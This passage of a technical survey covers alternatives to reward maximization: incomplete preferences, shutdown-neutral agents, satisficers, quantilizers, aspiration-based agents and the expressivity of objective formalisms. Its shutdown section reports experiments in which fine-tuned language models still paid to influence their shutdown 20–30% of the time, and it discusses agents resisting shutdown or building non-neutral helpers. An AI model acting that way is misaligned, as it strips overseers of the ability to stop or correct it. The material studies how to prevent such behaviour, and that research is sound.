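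In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues raise the further problem that some values may not be comparable at all. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of whether one can rank virtues such as happiness and justice, and ask how one would measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast in the same currency. A Markov reward ranks every pair of policies, so it can't leave two policies unranked, and neither can the four rules for vector rewards. Abel and colleagues don't conclude that researchers should abandon reward, but recommend that they know what they give up by using it and be open to other ways of describing goals.

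### Unranked options and the money pump

An agent with *incomplete preferences* leaves some pairs of options unranked, which is different from being indifferent between them. Suppose a traveller can't choose between a week in the mountains and a week by the sea. If she is indifferent, adding a ten-dollar voucher to the mountain week should make her prefer it. If the voucher improves the mountain week but she still can't choose, she has left the two holidays unranked.

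An easy way to produce incomplete preferences from a vector reward is to have the agent prefer one policy to another only if the first is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Under this rule, all four driving styles in the taxi example are unranked against one another.

The standard objection to incomplete preferences is a *money pump*. The traveller prefers the mountain week with the voucher (A+) to the mountain week without it (A), but doesn't rank either against the week by the sea (B).

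1. She starts with A+. Someone offers her B in exchange, and since she has no preference for A+ over B, she may accept.
2. She now has B. Someone offers her A in exchange, and she may accept that too.

She ends up with A and has lost the voucher for nothing. If she decides each swap by flipping a coin, this happens a quarter of the time.

Defenders of incomplete preferences reply that she can follow a simple rule of never choosing an option worse than one she has turned down. She turned down A+ when she swapped it for B, and A is worse than A+, so she refuses the second swap and keeps B. She can still end up with either A+ or B, so the rule doesn't force her to rank them.

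The rule requires memory, because a traveller who has B from the start may accept A, while one who gave up A+ may not. It is therefore another goal that depends on the past and needs state augmentation. Critics can also object that the traveller's choice between A and B depends on an offer that is no longer available. Over a long series of offers, she also turns down more options, and the rule then excludes more of the remaining ones. The reply shows that incomplete preferences need not lead to a sure loss, but an agent that follows the rule may gradually behave more like one with complete preferences.

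### Preferences only between histories of equal length

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at MIT, wants to use incomplete preferences to build agents that don't resist being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses Thornley's 2024 theorem about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause the press if it has the opposite preference.

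Thornley proposes giving the agent no preference between histories of different lengths, where length is the time until shutdown. The agent can still prefer one history to another of the same length. This lack of preference cannot be indifference, because if the agent were indifferent between a long history and both a good short history and a bad one, transitivity would make it indifferent between the two short histories.

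In choices with certain outcomes, such an agent picks a length at random and then the best history of that length. For uncertain outcomes, Thornley derives a further condition with the help of additional assumptions. As Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, state it, if lotteries $X$ and $Y$ give positive probability to the same finite set of lengths, the agent chooses $X$ over $Y$ whenever

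$$\sum_l u(X\mid l)>\sum_l u(Y\mid l)$$

Here $u(X\mid l)$ is the expected utility of $X$ if the history has length $l$. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear, so the agent gains nothing by changing them.

Suppose an agent scores 4 in a short run and 10 in a long one, and both are equally likely. It can give up 1 point in either run to lower the chance of the short run to 10 percent. This raises its expected score from 7 to 8.4, so an expected utility maximizer makes the trade. Thornley's agent doesn't, because the sum of its scores in the two runs falls from 14 to 12.

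The author calculates that leaving out the probabilities can distort other choices. Even if a run has only a 1 percent chance of being short, the agent will accept 1 point less if the run is long to get 2 points more if it is short. The designer can reduce this effect by carefully choosing the scale of the utilities for each run length.

### Training and testing such agents

To train an agent in this way, Thornley and his co-authors let it go through the same environment many times without remembering earlier runs. In run $i$, a coin of value $c$ earns

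$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\;\frac{c}{m}$$

where $a$ is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, $k$ is the number of available lengths, $m$ is the highest total it could collect in a run of that length, and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose $\lambda=0.9$ and there are two lengths. If the agent has chosen the long run in eight of the first ten runs, the next long run pays 0.73 times the usual reward, and the next short run pays 1.37 times as much. Since the agent can't remember what it chose, it can't alternate, and its best policy is to flip a coin.

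Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced this reward and proved that any policy that maximizes it is maximally *neutral*, meaning that its choice of length has the highest possible entropy, and maximally *useful*, meaning that it collects as much as possible for whatever length it chose. They tested the method only on simple agents that stored their policies in tables.

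Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 small grid worlds and tested them on 200 new ones. Each grid contained coins and a button that delayed shutdown. Agents trained with the PPO and A2C algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, where 1 means choosing evenly between two episode lengths. They were 11 and 18 percent more useful than agents trained with ordinary rewards. The researchers suspect that the random choices reduced overfitting. In a newer version of the paper, *Towards shutdownable agents*, they fine-tuned two language models on 2048 multiple-choice prompts and tested them on a new kind of prompt, in which the model could give something up to influence when shutdown happened.

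| Measure | Qwen3-8B, before → after | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the longer history | 0.995 → 0.487 | 0.789 → 0.502 |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 → 0.297 | 0.418 → 0.227 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 0.594 → 0.006 | 0.530 → 0.000 |

The training clearly carried over to the new prompts, but only in part. Thornley's condition requires the probability of giving up score to influence shutdown to be zero, and it was still between 20 and 30 percent. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so left its score for each length unchanged or even improved it, which suggests that it had partly learned to avoid all such options. The models only picked answers about hypothetical shutdowns, so these experiments provide little evidence about agents that could resist a real one.

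### Objections to the proposal

Thorstad's main objection is that neutral agents perform worse. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or press a button and collect two in a longer one. An ordinary agent presses the button, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and collects 1.5 coins on average. If the long run offers 1000 coins, the neutral agent averages 500.5, yet it still gets a perfect usefulness score, because the score compares it only with other runs of the same length. Thorstad compares the agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he is better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

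Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, but they accept this because an agent that reliably chose the longer run would have the kind of preference that might lead it to resist shutdown. The loss is also limited in these examples. With two lengths, a neutral agent always collects at least half as much as the best agent, and the operators can extend a run themselves if they want more. The loss is harder to avoid when an agent has to keep itself running without help. If a breakdown counts as the end of the history, a neutral agent won't spend anything to prevent one.

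Thorstad also doubts that the problem is severe enough to justify the proposal's drawbacks. He compares the agent to his dog, who wants to eat disgusting things but drops them when told to. An agent that cares about what people want can likewise treat a request to shut down as evidence that continuing would be harmful. Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, but an agent that respects people's wishes would care after such a request. Thorstad is right that the theorem alone doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. But his alternative works only if the agent already cares enough about people's wishes, and Thornley's proposal is meant for cases where designers have failed to make it care.

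Another objection is that a neutral agent could create other agents that aren't neutral. In the online discussion of the newer version, Thornley concedes that the proposal doesn't rule this out, since creating helpers might improve the agent's results however long it runs before shutdown. He replies that exact copies would be neutral too, and that producing capable agents with different preferences would require a new training process, which carries its own risk of producing the wrong preferences. A neutral agent also wouldn't give up anything to hide such helpers in order to delay shutdown, so he expects people to notice them.

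## Agents that stop short of maximizing

The neutral agents in the previous section still maximize once they have picked a length. A designer can instead keep an ordinary utility function and change how hard the agent pursues it. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's resource model takes the best feasible strategy, so it will strip the resources from a region it doesn't care about for even the smallest gain elsewhere. An agent that can settle for less might leave the region alone.

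### Accepting anything good enough

The oldest such rule is *satisficing*, which accepts any option that meets a threshold. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, credit it to a 1956 paper by Herbert Simon. In their version, the agent chooses with equal probability among all options whose expected utility is at least $t$. If four plans have expected utilities of 2, 6, 9 and 10 and the threshold is 6, the agent picks each of the last three a third of the time. An agent that doesn't have to choose with equal probability can save a lot of computation by stopping its search at the first plan that meets the threshold.

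The threshold has to apply to expected utility, because a maximizer with a capped goal still has a reason to keep going. Suppose an agent gets utility 1 for making at least 100 paperclips and 0 otherwise. If it maximizes expected utility, it has a reason to keep recounting the paperclips and guarding the factory, since each precaution makes success slightly more likely. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 can stop once success is 95 percent likely.

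But a satisficer has no reason to prefer the modest plan. In the Bit Universe example where the agent ignores region $h$, sparing $h$ gives utility 2 and stripping it gives 4, so a threshold of 2 permits both. The best-known objection to satisficers, noted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is that building a maximizer can be an extremely effective way to satisfice. A powerful maximizer with the same utility function would meet any achievable threshold, and the satisficing rule does not penalize building one.

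*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies thresholds to language models through SITAlign, a method that maximizes one reward for the model's answer while requiring other rewards to reach set levels. For example, it could look for the most helpful answer among those that are harmless enough. It does this during text generation, so the model doesn't need retraining and different users can have different thresholds. In the previous section's terms, this is constrained maximization. The agent satisfices only on the secondary rewards, so if the primary reward is flawed, the method still favours answers that exploit the flaw.

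### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a rule that makes extreme plans unlikely instead of merely optional. A *quantilizer* uses a utility function, a fraction $q$, and a *base distribution* $b$ over actions that the designer trusts, such as the actions a person would take in the same situation. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and goes down the list until their base probabilities add up to $q$. It then picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to its base probability. With $q=1$ the agent imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer over the actions the base distribution includes.

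Since the agent rescales a fraction $q$ of the base distribution to a total of 1, no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before:

$$P_q(a)\le\frac{b(a)}{q}$$

Now let $c(a)\ge0$ be the harm an action does. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a P_q(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \frac1q\sum_a b(a)\,c(a)$$

The expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times the base harm. For example, if harm means the probability of a disaster, the base risk is 0.001 and $q=0.01$, then the risk is at most 0.1.

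The inequality holds for every function $c$, so the designer doesn't have to know what the harm is. Quantilizing also has the highest expected utility of any rule with this guarantee. A rule that made some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as the base distribution does would break the bound if only that action were harmful. Every rule that keeps the bound must therefore keep the probability of each action $a$ at or below $b(a)/q$. Expected utility is highest when the top actions get this maximum probability, which is how quantilizing assigns it.

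For example, suppose there are 1000 equally likely plans with scores from 1 to 1000, and the highest-scoring plan is a disaster in a way its score doesn't reflect.

| Rule | Average score | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 500.5 | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 950.5 | 1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 995.5 | 10% |
| Maximizer | 1000 | 100% |

The first tenfold increase in risk adds 450 points, the second adds 45 and the third adds 4.5, so it makes sense to stop early. If a few plans scored far above the rest, stopping early would lose many more points.

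Quantilizers also partly answer the objection about building a maximizer. If the probability of building one is one in a million under the base distribution, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ does so with probability at most one in 10,000. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own rule when it improves itself or builds new agents. The protection depends entirely on the base distribution, and if that distribution describes what AI engineers do, building an optimizer may be common.

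### What the bound assumes

The bound's reliability depends on the base harm figure, which designers have to estimate. If 1000 recorded actions include no disaster, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent (at 95 percent confidence), and with $q=0.01$ the bound is then 30 percent. Designers need about 3000 recorded actions without a disaster to support a base harm of 0.001.

A record without harm may also mean only that nobody has tried anything dangerous. The bound still holds if dangerous actions remain rare in the distribution the agent samples from. For example, a record of ordinary programmers may show little harm because few of them could write a program that takes over other computers. But that low rate of harm no longer applies if a designer asks for actions typical of the world's best programmers.

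Ordinary actions can be a problem too. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the designer's true utility as $U+I$, where $U$ is the utility the agent knows and $I$ is everything the designer left out. If the average of $I$ under the base distribution is at least $-k$, and $I$ never exceeds $c$, then

$$\mathbb E_{P_q}[U+I]\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{P_q}[U]-\frac kq-\Big(\frac1q-1\Big)c$$

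With $c=0$, this is the bound from before. Suppose 99 percent of ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 10, and the remaining 1 percent do hidden harm of 990. The average of $I$ is zero, so the base distribution looks safe. If the harmful actions are also the top 1 percent by $U$, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ takes a harmful action every time. It does 990 of harm, which equals the formula's bound for $k=0$ and $c=10$, because it never takes the beneficial actions that offset the harm in the base distribution. Carey also proves that if $I$ has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation still has a guarantee.

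Repeated use weakens the bound further. Suppose an agent buys or sells one share at each of twenty steps, the base distribution is a fair coin, and $q=0.5$. Each decision is at most twice as likely as under the base distribution. But by taking its preferred action every time, the agent can produce with certainty a sequence that the coin would produce about once in a million runs. The factor for $N$ decisions is $(1/q)^N$ if the harm depends on the whole sequence, but it remains $1/q$ if the harms of separate decisions add up.

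The agent could instead quantilize once, over entire plans, which keeps the factor at $1/q$ for any kind of harm. But this gains very little over a long series of decisions. Suppose each of 1000 decisions has one right answer that the base distribution picks half the time. By the author's calculation, quantilizing whole plans with $q=0.01$ raises the average number of right answers from 500 to about 542, while quantilizing each decision with $q=0.5$ gets all 1000 right.

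*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version of quantilization for Markov decision processes, assuming that costs are independent. The resulting policy needs no memory, and an algorithm can find it in polynomial time, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. The assumption is hard to justify, however, and would be wrong for the sequence of trades.

### Quantilizers from demonstrations and language models

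Carey tested quantilizers on three games in which the agent's reward was a flawed proxy for the real goal. A car that had to climb out of a valley earned rewards for being far to the right, and a one-legged robot that had to hop forward earned rewards for leaning forward. A pinball player earned the normal score, although the designer didn't want it to trap the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned by imitating the best-scoring runs from sets of 901, 3,835 and 380 recorded human runs, respectively.

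Ordinary reinforcement learning agents exploited the flaw in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than these agents on the real goal in every game. However, only the robot quantilizer with $q=0.01$ did substantially better than plain imitation of all the runs, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. The theory offered a guarantee only in pinball. The results support quantilizing over maximizing a flawed reward, but give little reason to prefer quantilizing to imitation.

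One can approximate a quantilizer with a language model by sampling $N \approx 1/q$ answers and returning the best. The bound carries over exactly, because an answer can be returned only if it is among the $N$ samples, and the probability of that is at most $N$ times its base probability. The best of 100 answers therefore has at most 100 times the expected harm of a single answer, the same limit as for $q=0.01$. This holds only for a fixed model, since training the model for best-of-$k$ objectives changes the base distribution.

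*Quantilizers and Generative Models* expresses doubt that quantilization makes language models much more useful for safety. The base distribution comes from asking a model to continue a text in which a good person describes how they would carry out a task. The model may write as someone who merely believes they are good. Asking for an extremely capable person, or taking the best of many samples, makes the answers more powerful but less typical of the distribution the designer trusted. Eventually a sample may imitate a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. The gain is also small for the number of samples required, since 100 samples provide only $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6, bits of selection.

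One commenter replied that quantilizers aren't meant to make such models safer, but to be safer than other optimizers when the training data really are safe. The commenter considered unsafe training data a bigger problem than the statistical tradeoff, and suggested avoiding the extra sampling by training a second model on the selected answers. That works once, but each round of keeping the best tenth can make an answer ten times as likely, so after three rounds it can be 1000 times as likely as in the original model.

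### Aiming at a target

An *aspiration-based* agent tries to achieve a particular expected return instead of the highest one. If its two options are worth 2 and 10 and its target is 5, it takes the second with probability $p$, where

$$10p+2(1-p)=5$$

so $p=0.375$. Always taking one option misses the target, while the right mixture hits it. As with even coverage, no fixed reward makes this mixture the only optimum.

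For tasks with many steps, the agent has to turn its target into a new target for each state it might reach. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, show how to do this so that the original target is always met. With a single measure of performance, the agent first computes the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from each state, $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$, and after each action, $Q_{\min}$ and $Q_{\max}$. Suppose it has chosen action $a$ with target $e$. It works out how far $e$ lies along the range for that action, then picks the point equally far along the range for the next state:

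$$\lambda=\frac{e-Q_{\min}(s,a)}{Q_{\max}(s,a)-Q_{\min}(s,a)},\qquad e'=V_{\min}(s')+\lambda\,\big[V_{\max}(s')-V_{\min}(s')\big]$$

For example, suppose an action leads with equal probability to state X, from which the agent can achieve anything from 0 to 4, or to state Y, from which it can achieve anything from 4 to 16. The range for the action is 2 to 10. A target of 5 is 0.375 of the way along that range, so the new target is 1.5 in X and 8.5 in Y, which average 5. The agent has to remember its current target because it could reach the same state with different targets.

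The target can also be a range, or a set of acceptable values for several measures at once. In an example from Dima and colleagues, an agent should buy ten apples or oranges in total for at most one euro each. With $d$ measures, the agent replaces the lowest and highest totals with the results of $d+1$ reference policies. Computing these results takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions, and each later decision takes time polynomial in $d$. They conjecture from numerical experiments that the effort of finding suitable reference policies grows only linearly with $d$. Their method requires a finite environment where the probabilities are known and no state can recur. They mention only preliminary results for learned agents, with one measure, which suggest that learning can replace planning.

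Many policies usually meet the same target, so the designer can choose among them for safety. Suppose the options are worth 2, 4, 6 and 10 and the target is an expected value of 5. The agent can mix 2 and 10, with a variance of 15, or mix 4 and 6 equally, with a variance of 1. In the general method, the agent first picks any action, then finds others that can bring the expected value to the target. If it first picks the option worth 6, it can take that option with probability 0.75 and the option worth 2 otherwise.

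One criterion for the free choice is to stay close to a default policy, for instance one learned from people. Another is to avoid states with high *disordering potential*, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to. In a deterministic environment where every sequence of actions leads through different states, disordering potential is the logarithm of the number of sequences, so an agent that chooses between two actions at each of ten steps has 10 bits. This measure resembles empowerment, but the agent tries to keep it low. Dima and colleagues advise against fully optimizing these criteria, since that could bring back the problems of maximizing. They suggest only making actions with worse scores less likely.

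The guarantee covers only the average, so an agent that should buy ten apples could buy none half the time and twenty the other half, unless it also keeps the variance low. It could also build a maximizer and balance it with something useless, so the protection against drastic actions has to come from the extra criteria. An agent whose target range runs from some minimum up to the highest achievable total starts as a satisficer. As it passes the range on, the range can shrink and no longer include the maximum, so the agent may avoid maximizing in cases where a satisficer wouldn't.

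### Keeping options open without optimizing

Turner and Tadepalli ask whether such rules remove the tendency to keep options open. In their Pac-Man example, the player can either die at once by running into a ghost or survive and reach a cherry or an apple. As in Turner's earlier argument about optimal agents, they count the variants of a utility function made by permuting its values among the outcomes. The values 10, 5 and 0 give six variants. The author calculated the last column.

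| Rule | Survival likelier | Tie | Death likelier | Average probability of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Pick the lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Satisfice with threshold 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Pick an outcome at random | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Always pick the ghost | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The result depends on *retargetability*. A rule is retargetable from death to survival if, whenever it favours death, swapping utilities in some fixed way makes it favour survival. If there are $n$ such swaps and they all lead to different variants, at least $n$ times as many variants favour survival as favour death. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, provided the larger set of options contains $n$ copies of the smaller one. The average column shows why the result doesn't depend on maximizing.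 If a rule distinguishes outcomes only by their utilities, each outcome gets the same total probability over the six variants, and two of the three outcomes require survival.

The rules in the table choose between outcomes, so the agent must be competent enough to bring about whichever one it picks. An agent that picks a destination at random must still be able to drive there. Turner and Tadepalli use the video game Montezuma's Revenge to make the same point about trained agents. DQN, an early deep learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so no change of reward could redirect it to another. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will stay for a key if keys earn more reward than swords, and leave for a sword if the two rewards are swapped. They speculate that better training methods will generally be easier to redirect and will therefore produce more agents that seek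 power. They reasoned about the game rather than running an experiment, and their argument still counts all variants equally, which critics of the earlier theorems disputed.

The result need not hold for a rule that depends on something that stays fixed when the utilities change. The safety criteria of aspiration-based agents can stay fixed in this way, and so can a quantilizer's base distribution. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers quantilizers only if the base distribution is uniform over the options. If the base distribution instead gives the ghost a probability of 98 percent and each fruit 1 percent, a quantilizer with $q=0.5$ picks the ghost at least 96 percent of the time in all six variants, by the author's calculation. With $q=0.01$, it always picks the outcome with the highest utility, so it survives in four of the six variants, just like a maximizer.

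## How the proposals compare in expressive power and cost

Quantilizers and aspiration-based agents change how hard an agent pursues a score. Most of the other proposals change the score itself, so one can compare them by which rankings of policies each can produce. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison for 17 formalisms, or ways of specifying objectives. These include Markov rewards, average rewards, temporal logic, reward machines, history utilities, functions of the occupancy measure and several ways of combining a vector of rewards.

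### How to read the diagram

An environment here has finitely many states and actions, and an objective ranks all policies in it, possibly with ties. Let $\mathrm{Ord}_X(E)$ be the set of rankings that formalism $X$ can produce in environment $E$. Then $X$ can express $Y$ if

$$\mathrm{Ord}_X(E)\supseteq \mathrm{Ord}_Y(E)\quad\text{for every environment } E$$

Reward machines can express Markov rewards, because a machine with a single state applies the same reward function at every step. A proposal $X$ can't express another proposal $Y$ if there is even one environment where $Y$ produces a ranking that $X$ can't.

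Subramani and colleagues compared all 289 ordered pairs of formalisms and drew the results as a diagram. An arrow or chain of arrows from one formalism to another means that the first can express everything the second can. If no chain leads from the first to the second, the second can produce at least one ranking that the first can't. Arrows in both directions mean the two are equally expressive.

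The most expressive formalism states the ranking of all policies directly. It can express any ranking by definition, but it doesn't help the designer work out the ranking. Two formalisms come next in expressive power, and each can express some rankings that the other can't. One assigns every policy an arbitrary number. The other compares policies by their vectors of expected returns and can rank those vectors in any way.

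A numerical score can separate two policies that differ only in states they never reach, as in the steady-state example, while vectors of returns can't. But only a ranking of vectors can express exact lexicographic priority. Suppose safety can take any value between 0 and 1, and timeliness breaks ties. A numerical score would need a separate interval for each level of safety, to leave room for the levels of timeliness. Each interval would contain a different fraction, but there are more levels of safety than fractions, so no such score exists. This difference has little practical importance because a computer stores only finitely many levels.

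Functions that assign a number to each occupancy measure are the next most expressive, followed by history utilities. History utilities can express every objective that temporal logic, average rewards or reward machines can. Markov rewards are near the bottom of the ranking. They are less expressive than reward machines, but they can express some objectives that temporal logic cannot.

### Two separating examples

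In the first example, an agent starts in a room, leaves with probability $\alpha$ at every step, and can't come back. The temporal-logic goal "never leave" gives a policy a score of 1 if $\alpha=0$ and 0 otherwise, because an agent with any positive $\alpha$ almost surely leaves eventually. A policy with $\alpha=0.0001$ therefore ties with one with $\alpha=1$.

No reward machine can produce this ranking, because with discounting, a tiny change in $\alpha$ can change the expected return only slightly. For example, with a reward of 1 for each step in the room and $\gamma=0.99$, the expected return is 100 for $\alpha=0$, about 99 for $\alpha=0.0001$, about 91 for $\alpha=0.001$ and 1 for $\alpha=1$. If all policies with positive $\alpha$ had the same return, the policy with $\alpha=0$ would have that return too, so never leaving would not rank above them.

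Reward machines can also express some rankings of policies that temporal logic can't. Suppose there is one state and three actions, and the designer ranks "always A" above "always B" above "always C". Each policy produces one history, and a formula is either true or false of it, so a formula can sort the policies into at most two levels. A reward machine can express all three levels by assigning rewards of 1, 0 and −1 to the actions. So neither formalism is more expressive than the other.

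The second example is a goal that history utilities can't express. An agent goes left with probability $p$ and otherwise right. The designer wants $p$ to be at least one half but doesn't care how far above. This is easy to express by applying a function to the expected return. Going left earns 1 and going right earns 0, and the function gives 1 for expected returns of at least 0.5 and 0 for lower ones. With a history utility, "always left" is worth $u_L$ and an even mixture is worth $(u_L+u_R)/2$. These must tie, so $u_L=u_R$, but then "always right", which should rank lower, ties with them too.

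A satisficer's distinction between acceptable and unacceptable policies has the same form, since it treats every expected utility above the threshold as equally good. History utilities therefore can't express it, although it uses only an ordinary reward and a threshold. It also violates the independence axiom. Subramani and colleagues point out that if there are finitely many histories and only their probabilities matter, any ranking that history utilities can't express violates independence or continuity. They ask whether someone who accepts both axioms would gain much from the more expressive formalisms.

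### What the comparison leaves out

Some of the formalisms owe their expressive power to a technicality. Subramani and colleagues prove that applying an arbitrary function to the return of a single run is as expressive as an arbitrary history utility. For example, if there are three possible steps with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and $\gamma=0.1$, a history that begins with steps worth 1, 0 and 2 has a return that begins 1.02. The digits record the history, so a function of the return can give every history its own value. But an ordinary floating-point number has only about 16 significant digits, so it can't record a history of much more than 16 steps. Similarly, a function of several expected returns can match any function of occupancy only if the designer uses enough reward functions. With 100 states and four actions, the proof uses 40,000.

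The comparison covers only *stationary* policies, which choose actions from the current state and ignore the past. Without memory, a courier's chance of visiting both places depends only on the shares of trips to A and B, so a function of occupancy can rank such couriers correctly. Occupancy isn't enough to rank couriers with memory, as the earlier pair showed. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that rankings of occupancy measures no longer cover reward machines once policies can use memory. All their negative results carry over to policies with memory, but some of the positive ones don't.

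The definition also lets the designer choose a new specification for each environment. An ordinary reward can match a modal one in any single known environment, so modal goals add no expressive power by this standard. The definition excludes incomplete preferences because it requires complete rankings, and it excludes the step-dependent discounts of the Markov Reward Theorem because it requires a fixed discount.

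Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is "both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques". They base this on the state of existing algorithms, not on a proof, and leave a systematic study of the tradeoff to future work.

### Counting the cost of generality

A simple count shows why full generality is expensive. Suppose there are ten possible observation-action pairs and a run has twenty steps. There are then $10^{20}$ possible histories, and an unrestricted history utility has a separate value for each. At eight bytes per value, storing them would take 800 million terabytes. Assumptions about the goal reduce the number quickly:

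| Assumption about the goal | Values to specify |
|---|---|
| None | $10^{20}$ |
| Only the number of times each pair occurs matters | about 10 million |
| Only the total of whole-number rewards from 0 to 9 matters | 10 rewards and 181 utilities |
| The utility is a sum, with rewards that depend on the pair and the step number | 200 |
| A reward machine with four states keeps track of the past | 40 updates and 40 rewards |
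| The utility is a discounted sum of Markov rewards | 10 rewards and 1 discount factor |

*Additivity* lets the designer value steps separately, and it can give the agent feedback before the run ends. Suppose the ten pairs are the digits on a lock, and the utility is 1 for a single 20-digit code and 0 otherwise. This goal takes only twenty digits to write down, but it can still be hard to pursue. An agent that doesn't know the code and sees only its score at the end of each run needs about $5\times10^{19}$ runs on average, or about 1600 years at a billion runs per second. If each correct digit earns a reward immediately, ten runs are enough. The agent enters only 0s in the first run, only 1s in the second, and so on up to 8s in the ninth, and then enters the correct code in the tenth.

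*Finite memory* limits how many histories the agent has to tell apart. Kar and colleagues note that their learned memory would lose nothing if it had room for every history, but they aim to find a much smaller one that still leads to high reward.

*Recursion* lets the agent update a summary of the past after each step and plan from that summary. The highest reward so far is one such summary, although it isn't a sum. Recursion saves computation only if the summary has few possible values, like the 181 totals in the table.

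If a goal is linear in occupancy, we can find the best policy in a small, known environment by linear programming. Concave functions of occupancy keep much of this advantage, but arbitrary functions don't. Even if we round the shares of time spent on the ten pairs to whole percentages, there are over four trillion possible combinations, and an arbitrary function could give each one its own value.

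Expressive power is therefore a poor guide to how hard a particular goal is to compute. Functions of occupancy are near the top of the diagram, but the goal of even coverage, which is one of these functions, is among the easier goals to compute.

### The proposals side by side

In the table, memory means what the agent must store in addition to the current state.

| Proposal | What is scored | Memory needed | Planning or learning method | Guarantee available | Main weakness |
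|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed Markov reward | Each step | None | Bellman equation | Converges to the optimal values | Can't express many goals that depend on the past |
| Final-state goal | Last state | None | Search over strategies, or rewards for changes in utility | Optimal in a known model | Ignores what happens on the way |
| Unrestricted history utility | Whole history | Up to the whole history | Search over histories | An optimal policy exists if runs are finite | Exponentially many histories |
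| Universal agent with a utility function | Whole history, averaged over computable environments | Whole history | Approximation only | An optimal policy exists if the utility is continuous | No program can compute it exactly |
| Temporal logic | Truth of a formula | State of an automaton | Planning over pairs of environment and automaton states | Learnable if a fixed deadline settles the verdict | No partial credit |
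| Reward machine | Each step, given past events | Machine state | Ordinary reinforcement learning on pairs of states | Near-optimal after polynomially many samples | Some goals need exponentially many machine states |
| Best or worst reward | One extreme step | Extreme reward so far | Bellman equation with a record | Values converge | Ignores most of the run |
| Concave utility or CVaR | Return, or its worst outcomes | Return so far, plus a threshold for CVaR | Bellman equation with the return so far | Optimal in small, known environments | Possible returns can multiply, and CVaR plans can be inconsistent |
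| Best of $k$ tries | Highest return | Best earlier return and current return | Planning with rounded rewards | Near-optimal in polynomial time | Can reduce success on a single try |
| Average coverage | Occupancy measure | None | Ordinary learning with a changing reward | Bounded number of rounds | Single runs can be uneven |
| Modal goal | What the agent could do | None | Learned values for side tasks | No convergence proof yet | Depends on good estimates of the agent's abilities |
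| Vector reward | Several expected returns | None for averages, running totals for single runs | Weighted sums or linear programs | Exact for linear constraints in small, known environments | One reward can rarely reproduce the full ranking |
| Neutrality about run length | Histories of equal length | None | Lower rewards for lengths chosen often | Optimal policies in training are neutral | Gives up performance |
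| Quantilizer | Expected utility among trusted actions | None | Sampling from a base distribution | Harm at most $1/q$ times the base harm | Only as safe as the base distribution |
| Aspiration-based agent | Distance from a target | Current target | Passing the target on at each step | Meets the target on average | Needs separate safety criteria |

The proposals don't all serve the same purpose, as the last column shows. A reward machine describes a task more precisely, and a quantilizer limits the damage if the description is wrong. A designer could combine them by quantilizing over the total reward from a reward machine.

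### Learning each kind of goal from people

If designers can't write a goal down, they can try to learn it from people's judgements. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People find it hard to give a paragraph a meaningful score but can reliably say which of two is better. An algorithm fits a reward function to many such comparisons, and then an agent learns to maximize that reward. The usual statistical model, named after Bradley and Terry, assumes that a person prefers history $A$ to history $B$ with probability

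$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

where $R$ is the score of the whole history. In principle $R$ could be any history utility. But *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that researchers commonly assume a sum of Markov rewards. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also builds the score of a clip from separate predictions for each step.

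The courier example shows what goes wrong if this assumption is false. Suppose people always prefer AB to AA and BA to BB, and the model adds up one reward for each trip to A and another for each trip to B. As before, the first preference requires a higher reward for B than for A, and the second requires the reverse. If both comparisons are equally common, the best fit gives A and B the same reward and predicts every answer with probability one half, however much data is collected.

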